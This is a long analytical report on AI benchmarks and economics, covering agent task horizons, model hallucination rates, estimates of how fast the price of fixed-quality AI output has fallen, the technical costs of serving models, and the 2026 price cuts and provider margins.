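At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's 131 days. The horizon at 80% success hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve also became flatter, which suggests that they still fail too often on short ones. The 80% figures lie well outside the two measured ranges and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though the October figure matches Naam's. On this reading, Naam is right about reliable work, and the benchmark trend is a fair guide to how fast agents are becoming able to do a task at all.

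Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort both results. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. If researchers learn which tasks suit an agent, success rates will rise even with the same model. If they instead delegate harder work as models improve, the rates will understate the progress.

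An agent that often fails can still be very useful to someone who checks its work. In an OpenAI survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The researchers work for OpenAI, but their nearly unanimous answer would be surprising if agents were good for only 16 minutes of work.

The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for inference systems. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

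### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Leading models differ even more in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures this rate among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, had a rate of 59%.

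Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, so both score 60% on a test that counts only correct answers. If the first model answers 59% of the remaining 40 questions wrongly and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 28% of all its answers are false. If the second answers only 4% of them wrongly, it gives fewer than two wrong answers, and under 3% of all its answers are false.

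## How fast has the price of a given quality fallen?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Other published estimates range from about twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers held different things fixed or started at different dates. Over part of the same period, the best models became more expensive to run and customers' total spending rose.

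### Measuring the rate

To track the price of a given quality, researchers choose a score, record the lowest price for it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price. They use the logarithm because a price that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

In March 2025 Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. One of its series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. These models each set a new low price for that score:

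| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line is

$$\ln P(t) = a - bt, \qquad b \approx 3.7 \text{ per year},$$

so the price falls by a factor of $e^{3.7}$, or about 40, each year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 310-fold in 21 months, which is 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price, at $53, and ends below Phi 4's, at $0.08. With six prices, a reasonable change of method moves the answer by half.

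The chosen score also matters. Guessing gets 25% on this test, so GPT-4's 33% was a low bar that small models soon cleared.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the score. The price fell slowest for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU and fastest for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, which went from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, and the 900-fold figure extends that pace to a full year. Most of the fall came from a single release, Phi 4, which was priced at one-eighteenth of the previous cheapest model. Epoch AI cautioned that its fastest rates all came from the latest year of data and might not last.

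Stanford University's AI Index 2025 contains another widely quoted figure. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Silicon Canals adds that performance was measured on MMLU and that Epoch AI supplied some of the data, so the figure is not an independent check on Epoch AI's.

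Over those 23 months, the price fell by an average of about 20-fold a year. Silicon Canals describes the period as about 18 months, which would make the rate more than 40-fold a year. The starting date makes an even larger difference. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, so the first tenfold drop took little more than three months. From March 2023 to October 2024, the price fell only about 8-fold a year.

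### From price per token to price per answer

Both of these estimates use the price per token, so they ignore how many tokens each model needs for an answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this. (Three of the four also wrote the paper on "meek" models.) They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest prices on offer at the time, which gave the price of the whole run. They then fitted

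$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} + \beta_2 t,$$

where $Y$ is the score as a fraction and $t$ is time in years. The middle term allows for better models costing more, so $\beta_2$ measures how the price changes at a constant score. In their main analysis they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it.

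The data cover April 2024 to November 2025. AIME here means a set of practice problems for the mathematics competition of that name, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

| Benchmark | Price points | Yearly fall | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

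The overall estimated fall in price is 5- to 10-fold a year. The software estimate is so uncertain that its interval includes a price rise. Putting the poor-value models back in reduces the yearly falls to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues say they found lower rates than Epoch AI did in 2025 because they accounted for the number of tokens used, started their data later, and included far more models. The later start probably matters more than the token counts, because none of the price-setting models in Epoch AI's data is a reasoning model. In the GPQA Diamond series above, the price fell from $0.50 in March 2024 to $0.12 in December, a rate of about sixfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar rate, 5.3-fold a year, for roughly the same test and period, even though Epoch AI counted only the price per token.

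The rate also depends on how high the score is. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the top range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range.

### How much of the fall is technical progress?

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to split the price decline into its causes. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they used open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can serve. Competition should therefore keep the price of these models near the cost of running them. Among the best-value open-weight models, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME.

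An earlier estimate put the fall in hardware costs at 30% a year, which makes computation 1.4 times cheaper. Dividing by that leaves about 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on AIME, which they attribute to algorithmic efficiency in a broad sense that includes better training data. They attribute the remaining difference between all models and open ones to competition:

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
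|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Product | 5.3 | 11.7 |

(The products use unrounded factors.) The algorithmic efficiency factors are close on the two benchmarks, and almost all of the difference is in the competition factor. That factor is what remains of the price decline after dividing out the other two. If closed developers improved their methods faster than open ones, for instance, that technical gain would appear in the table as competition.

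The threefold figure also depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. Many of those models were built for speed or for other kinds of task, so the best-value models are a better guide to what was technically possible, and the full set is a better guide to what the average open model offered.

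### Thirteenfold a year

Roodman had data up to 2026 and also counted the tokens each model used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the AIME practice problems, research-level mathematics from FrontierMath, chess puzzles and a set of puzzles based on unfamiliar games. On average, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% every quarter.

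A price that falls by 47% keeps 53% of its value. Over four quarters it keeps

$$0.53^4 \approx 0.079,$$

which is a fall of 12.7-fold, or 13-fold with the unrounded rate. The time it takes to halve is

$$3 \text{ months} \times \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.53} \approx 3.3 \text{ months}.$$

The rate varied by subject. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles. The mathematics figures are within the interval Gundlach and colleagues gave for AIME, so the two analyses conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

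Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later the pace had slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they did not test this. The slowdown may also explain why Gundlach and colleagues found such different rates for high and low scores, since the highest scores are usually the most recently reached. It also helps explain Epoch AI's 900-fold figure, because that series covered only the first seven months after GPT-4o's release.

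The most striking example is on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at about $0.30 per question and the company's small model GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. The 75% is on a scale where pure guessing counts as zero. It corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct, which is what a model would get if it knew three-quarters of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest.

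Roodman and Bye date o3 to January 31, 2025 and put the interval at just under 18 months. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on that day and the full o3 in April, so the fall may have taken only about 15 months. The fall is extreme either way. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls 47-fold in 18 months. Even the price of a newly reached score would fall only about 140-fold in that time, if its rate of decline slowed evenly from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years.

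Prices also fall in steps. On FrontierMath, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Someone measuring costs on that benchmark in early 2026 could have concluded that the decline had ended.

Roodman and Bye compare the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given quality of AI with the falls in the cost of DNA sequencing and computing. Sequencing costs fell 1.84-fold a year from 2001 to 2025, and computing costs fell 1.51-fold a year from 1940 to 2001. The AI series covers the first few years of a new market and always follows the cheapest product, which makes its fall look faster by comparison, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

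A more serious worry is that equal scores may not mean equal quality. If developers train small models on questions like those in the test, a cheap model can match an expensive one's score but do worse at real work. The measured price then falls faster than the price of equal quality. As Pplware reports, Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and adds that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model, so they save less than the index implies.

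A reader named Mira commented on Roodman and Bye's article that even a perfect measure of the model's price would leave out other costs of finished work, such as retries, checking and human approval. If a task costs $1 for the model and $5 for a person to check it, a 13-fold fall in the model's price reduces the total from $6 to about $5.08, or by 15%.

### Why list prices fall more slowly

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured list prices without holding quality fixed. Du sorted models into three tiers and estimated how long the price of input tokens took to halve in each:

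| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold |

The trend in flagship prices explains only 3% of their variation, so there is hardly a trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which companies introduced at much higher prices than their other models.

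Because the tiers are defined by price, the trends within them leave out most of the fall in the price of a given quality. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023. By early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and beat it on most benchmarks. GPT-4 is in the flagship tier and Gemini 2.0 Flash is in the economy tier, so neither tier's trend includes this 300-fold drop. Du's overall figure, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, is a fall of about fourfold a year, which is faster than in any single tier.

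*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the method matters, even within a single dataset of 3,208 models from 86 providers. Statistical agencies usually measure software prices by following the same product over time, and by that method prices fell about 10% a year (0.10 log points) over 2025 and 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and usually release a cheaper or better one instead. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing a closed model's price.

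Zhu then estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and measured the change in price at constant ability. By this measure, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models raised token use faster than the price per token fell.

This seems to contradict Roodman, who also counted tokens. The most likely explanation is that Roodman tracked the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu measured the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. A buyer who compares prices every few months could get close to Roodman's rate, while one who keeps buying a typical model could save little or nothing per task.

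Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test questions in training, hardly changed the ranking of the models but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, enough to multiply or divide the yearly factor by 1.6. The price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which is harder to measure than which one is better.

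The estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | cheapest token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| AI Index | 2022 to 2024 | cheapest token at GPT-3.5's score | about 20-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024 to 2025 | benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13-fold |
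| Zhu | 2025 to 2026 | average token at fixed ability | about 2-fold |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | list price within a price tier | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

For a buyer who needs a fixed level of performance and is willing to switch models, the most relevant estimates are those from Gundlach and colleagues and from Roodman, because they account for the number of tokens used and make like-for-like comparisons. Together they suggest that the price has fallen roughly 5- to 15-fold a year, faster for performance levels that models have only just reached and slower for older ones.

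### The best models

By contrast, the price of running the best available model rose. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a record score on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. The range is wide partly because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, a co-author of Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, uses reasoning models to connect the two trends in the title. With enough reasoning tokens, a developer can pay for a record score today, and the same score will cost far less later. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and got a score that no cheaper setting could reach.

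Some of the improvement in quality therefore came from spending more to run the models. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the run constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning had improved models on those two benchmarks without directly raising the cost of running the models.

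The price per token of the best models fell slowly, from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a 1.4-fold fall per year. Setting a record became more expensive mostly because it took more tokens.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5.1's charge for storing text for reuse by 75%. The model still cost $3.69 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers were longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's November successor did better on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, so the frontier price can fall even as quality rises. Two months of evidence from one company are not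 enough to show that the trend has turned.

### What customers paid

Customers' bills combine falling prices with changes in what they buy. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Its head of insights, Peter Walker, published its figures in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026):

| | January 2025 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
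| Tokens per week | about 0.5 trillion | 164 trillion |
| Average price paid per million tokens | $0.77 | $0.14 |
| Implied spending per week | about $0.4 million | about $23 million |

Token use rose more than 300-fold and the average price fell by 82%, so spending rose about 60-fold. Much of that growth came from new customers, but existing ones spent more too. AI startups that were already paying at least $100 in September 2025 went on to use 18 times as many tokens and spend 5.1 times as much, so they paid 72% less per token. Large organisations used 5.1 times as many tokens, spent 2.4 times as much and paid 53% less per token.

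The average price paid on OpenRouter fell about 2.7-fold a year, much more slowly than the price of a fixed score. Many customers used part of the savings to move to better models instead of lowering their bills. The average also reflects two changes largely unrelated to the price of any particular model.

The average price paid per token can fall even if every list price stays the same, and one reason is the shift to open-weight models. These models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2026 but accounted for only 26% of the spending, which implies an average of about 6 cents per million tokens, compared with 26 cents for closed models. The average therefore falls when customers move simple work from closed to open-weight models.

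This happened within months at Vercel, which runs a similar service. The open-weight share of its tokens rose from 13% in April 2026 to 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In August alone the average price per token fell by 23.2%. The median price fell by only 7.6% among teams that used over 10 million tokens in July and again in August, so changes in who was buying, and how much, probably explain much of the larger drop.

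The other change is caching. An agent sends the same long text again at every step of a task, and providers charge much less for tokens they have already processed. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million new input tokens and 20 cents per million cached ones. If half of a customer's input is cached, the average price is $1.10 per million. If the cached share rises to 90%, the average falls to 38 cents, a 65% drop with no change in list prices. Each task may still cost more than before if the agent sends enough additional tokens.

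### How all of this can be true at once

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks on the best model available at $1 per task, for a total of $1,000. A year later, if the price falls at Roodman's average rate, the same quality costs 7.7 cents per task. The company can now use that quality for work that wasn't worth $1 per task, so it runs 20,000 tasks for $1,540. It also runs 1,000 harder tasks on the new best model at $3 each.

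The price at fixed quality has fallen 13-fold, and the price of the best model has tripled. The company now spends $4,540, more than four times as much as before, but its average price per task has fallen 78%, from $1 to 22 cents. If the old model still sells for $1, an index that tracks the same product over time would show no change.

Ord argues that further gains will mean higher running costs, and the disagreement over this is partly about which price matters in the long run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that users pay these costs every time, but argues that the cost of any given capability falls so quickly that the burden may not last. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $3,000 today would cost about $18 in two years. That helps a buyer who can wait, but a buyer who always needs the newest capability, for example to defend a network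 against attackers who have it too, would have to pay the frontier price each time.

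## What makes models cheaper to serve, and can it continue?

A price can fall because serving gets cheaper or because the seller accepts a lower margin. Margins can shrink only so far, so a long decline has to come mostly from lower costs. Those costs depend largely on how many tokens a provider gets from each hour of expensive chip time.

### What a token costs to produce

To write one token, a chip must read from memory the model's active parameters (the ones used for that token) and the stored context, a set of intermediate results for all the text so far. It must also do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Both the reading and the arithmetic grow with the number of active parameters. In an analysis that preceded *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call that number the most important factor in the price of serving a model.

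Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, all active, and each takes up one byte. It runs on a chip that has 140 gigabytes of memory and can read 5 trillion bytes from it and do 1,000 trillion operations a second. These are round figures close to those of Nvidia's H200. Assume the chip rents for $3 an hour and a user's context of 10,000 tokens takes up one gigabyte.

When the chip serves a single user, it reads 51 gigabytes per token, which takes 10.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time. The user gets 98 tokens a second, at a cost of $8.50 per million tokens.

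If 64 users share the chip, it still reads the parameters only once per step and uses them for everyone. Only the contexts and the arithmetic multiply. With $n$ users, the cost per token is

$$\frac{r}{n}\,\max\!\left(\frac{W+nK}{M},\ \frac{2Nn}{F}\right),$$

where $r$ is the rent per second, $W$ the size of the parameters in bytes, $K$ the size of one user's context, $M$ the memory speed, $N$ the number of active parameters and $F$ the number of operations per second. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip can read and calculate simultaneously.

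| Users at once | Context per user | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 98 | $8.50 |
| 10 | 10,000 tokens | 83 | $1.00 |
| 64 | 10,000 tokens | 44 | $0.30 |
| 90 | 10,000 tokens | 36 | $0.26 |
| 9 | 100,000 tokens | 36 | $2.59 |

Input tokens cost less. The model has the whole input from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, and the cost depends only on the arithmetic. In this example that comes to about 8 cents per million tokens, which helps explain why providers charge less for input than for output.

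Real costs are higher, because the example leaves out networking and staff and assumes the chip is always fully used. A provider whose chips stand idle half the time pays twice as much per token. Electricity matters less. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses a mid-range estimate of 0.5 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, which costs about 3.5 cents at American industrial rates. The paper also calculates that current hardware uses more than $10^{19}$ times the thermodynamic minimum energy, so this physical limit will not stop costs from falling in the next few years.

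### Savings that a provider can make once

Serving many users together, known as batching, cuts the cost in the example by 96%. Most of that saving comes from the first few dozen users. Going from 64 users to 90 saves only another 13%, and at 90 the memory is full. Long contexts fill the memory with far fewer users, so the cost in the last row of the table is ten times the cost in the row above it.

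Larger batches also make each user wait longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. In 2024 OpenAI charged half price to customers who could wait up to 24 hours for an answer, according to *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* (Ng, 2024).

Lower-precision numbers reduce how much data the chip has to read. If the parameters and contexts in the example took up 4 bits per number instead of 8, the cost for 64 users would fall by half, to 15 cents. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an investor's account of why prices were falling, Appenzeller (2024) expected the move from 16 bits to 4 to improve performance at least fourfold. But that move leaves only two more halvings before each number is a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so further rounding is increasingly likely to damage the model's answers.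 Ng notes that hosts of the same open model already differ in quality because they round differently, and Appenzeller doubted that rapid gains from lower precision would continue.

Most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are divided into groups, called experts. The model saves arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of its size.

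The savings in memory are much smaller. All 671 billion parameters must be held in memory, which at one byte each would fill five of the example's chips. Different users' tokens also go to different experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. If 64 users' tokens were assigned at random, they would need about 87% of the 256 experts at every step. The design therefore works best for large providers, which can spread the work of reading parameters from memory over thousands of users. Developers can make models sparser still, but they cannot repeat the step from using every parameter to using 5.5% of them.

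Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, discarding everything from the first rejected token on. The main model then adds one token of its own. If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average, with no loss of quality.

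A large batch leaves less arithmetic capacity idle, though. With 64 users in the example, checking five positions for each takes 32 milliseconds of arithmetic, longer than the 22.8 milliseconds of reading. The gain then falls to 2.4-fold, before counting the draft model's own computation. A company that already uses the method can expect a smaller further gain. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that hundreds of experiments on the company's draft model improved token generation by a little over 15%.

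Context caching lets a provider reuse intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Suppose an agent makes 30 requests for one task, starting with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adding 1,000 tokens each time. Caching would reduce the input tokens the model has to process from 735,000 to 39,000. The earlier text must stay exactly the same for this to work, so OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end.

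Caching is close to its limit for coding agents. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that providers already find 90% to 100% of the reusable text in the cache. The stored contexts still take up memory and take time to read, as the long-context row of the table shows.

Better software gets more work from the same chips. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite kernels, the programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chip. This and other kernel work cut total serving costs by 20%. Sol also helped spread requests more evenly across chips and find the best settings for different workloads, which engineers had set by rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. Using AI for this work may bring the savings sooner, but it does not raise a chip's maximum performance.

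### Savings that can recur

Small models trained on extra text are cheaper to serve but cost more to train. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla formula to find smaller models with the same loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Computation per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 1/2 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 1/4 |
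| 8.75 billion | no amount is enough | | 1/8 |

Halving the model's size adds 30% to the training computation, but the smaller model saves more than that once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving it again gives a net saving only after another 66 trillion. That is still not much for a widely used model, since Google's models were together processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, according to Litowitz and colleagues. A model used by a few research groups should stay larger, because running a smaller one would never save enough computation to offset the extra training.

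By the formula, the 8.75-billion-parameter model in the last row cannot match Chinchilla however much text it trains on, because the loss from its limited size alone is greater than Chinchilla's whole distance from the floor. The exact limit is doubtful, because the smaller models use far more text per parameter than most of the runs behind the formula. But with fixed methods and data, there is some size below which more training cannot make up for having fewer parameters.

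The saving can recur because better methods and data lower that limit. Appenzeller points out that by late 2024 a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed a model with 175 billion from three years earlier, a 5.6-fold reduction in size each year. Part of this reduction was a one-time correction, since developers had trained the older models on too little text. Exam scores may also overstate how much the small model could do.

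Distillation adds to this by training a small model to imitate a large one, using the large model's written answers or the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The probabilities contain more information than ordinary text. If the large model gives one word a 60% probability and another 35%, the small model learns from a single example that both are plausible. A small model cannot learn everything a large one has learned, but each new generation of large models provides better training material. Anthropic has added safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5 against distillation by outsiders, though a company can still distil its own models.

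A model can also learn to finish a task in fewer tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 by rewarding more direct routes to an answer as well as success. These gains can continue as long as models waste tokens on false starts and repeated checks, but some problems need long reasoning.

Better chips are the steadiest source of savings. If hardware costs fall 30% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the 30 cents in the example would drop to about 10 cents in three years without any change to the model. Chips designed for serving might reduce costs faster than the general trend. ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт* reports that OpenAI had brought its inference cost below $1 per million tokens, partly by combining different types of hardware, and had signed a $10 billion agreement with Broadcom to develop its own chips.

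A new type of model could bring a larger improvement. Gundlach and colleagues mention diffusion models, which can produce many tokens in parallel, and recurrent networks, whose cost per token stays the same however long the text is. Neither had replaced the transformer in the leading products.

### The price cuts of 2026

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its three new models, by 80%. Input fell from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens, and output from $6 to $1.20. The price of the mid-range Terra fell by 20%, and the price of Sol, the most capable, stayed the same. OpenAI had introduced the models only three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

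OpenAI credited efficiency for the 80% price cut, but the gains it quantified are too small to explain it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) repeats the 20% saving from kernels and the 15% gain from the draft model. Together they yield 1.4 times as many tokens per dollar, but an 80% cut at an unchanged margin would require five times as many. OpenAI called the savings from better load balancing dramatic but gave no figure for them. The 20% and 15% figures seem to describe Sol.

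OpenAI may have kept larger gains secret. The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had halved the cost of inference and were hiding the method even from colleagues, according to 龙, in *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密*. If Luna's cost halved between its launch and the price cut, the new price covers the new cost only if the original price was at least 2.5 times the original cost, a margin of at least 60%. Otherwise, OpenAI began selling Luna at a loss when it cut the price.

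Competition is the best-supported explanation for most of the cut. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V4 Flash at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. Its larger V4 Pro cost 43.5 and 87 cents. Woolf observes that Luna at its original price would have compared poorly with V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task. Both DeepSeek models are open, and companies that host open models have an extra advantage because, as Ng pointed out in 2024, they do not have to recover the cost of developing them.

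Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* notes that Luna equalled the benchmark score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about one-thirteenth of the price. Luna launched at 40% of GPT-5.4's price, and the July cut reduced its price to a fifth of that. On a logarithmic scale, nearly two-thirds of the total fall came from the July cut, which repriced an existing model. The price of a given level of quality can therefore drop very quickly without a matching improvement in technology.

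The evidence for efficiency is better for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists a price per token 20% below that of Opus 5 and a charge for reading cached text 60% lower. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs about 40% less, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens. These figures are consistent if cached text made up a third of a customer's Opus 5 bill. The price changes would then save a third, and using 10% fewer tokens would bring the saving to 40%.

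Unlike Luna, Opus 5.5 was a new model, so it could be designed to be cheaper to run. Anthropic said at the launch that it needed less computation than Opus 5, and later told investors in a prospectus that it had cut prices "while preserving our margins". That claim is more credible than ordinary marketing because a false statement in a prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on the same day, at half the price of its predecessor, and Woolf thinks the two companies were reacting to each other. Lower costs made Anthropic's price cut possible, but competition may have determined its timing and how much of the saving customers received.

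Prices had risen earlier in the year. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, and customers' actual costs rose by 49% to 92%, according to an OpenRouter study cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*. Anthropic kept its price per token unchanged for Opus 4.7, but a new tokenizer split the same text into up to 47% more tokens, and typical requests became 12% to 27% more expensive. Serving costs probably did not rise in spring and then collapse in summer. The companies could charge more while demand was strong and alternatives were weak.

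### What providers earn on serving

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing gives the clearest view of margins. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers cost the company $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $1.16 billion, for a margin of 12%. A year later it cost $2.38 billion against revenue of $16.29 billion, for a margin of 85%. Fees to cloud partners and marketing costs reduced that margin to 66%.

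Just before the price cuts of summer 2026, Anthropic charged paying customers nearly seven times what it spent on serving them. The margin was this high partly because Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand. The margin also had to cover research, which used most of the company's computing capacity.

An analyst at the data company PitchBook had estimated a much lower margin, about 44%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*. That is very close to the margin after all of Anthropic's computing costs, including research, so the estimates may differ mostly because they count different costs. Serving costs alone are the relevant figure for a buyer who wants to know how far prices could fall, but an investor has to consider all computing costs.

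Price cuts had reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly by the end of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4% of what it would otherwise have been. The company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because it had to rent extra chips at short notice. Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, so the figures include little of its effect.

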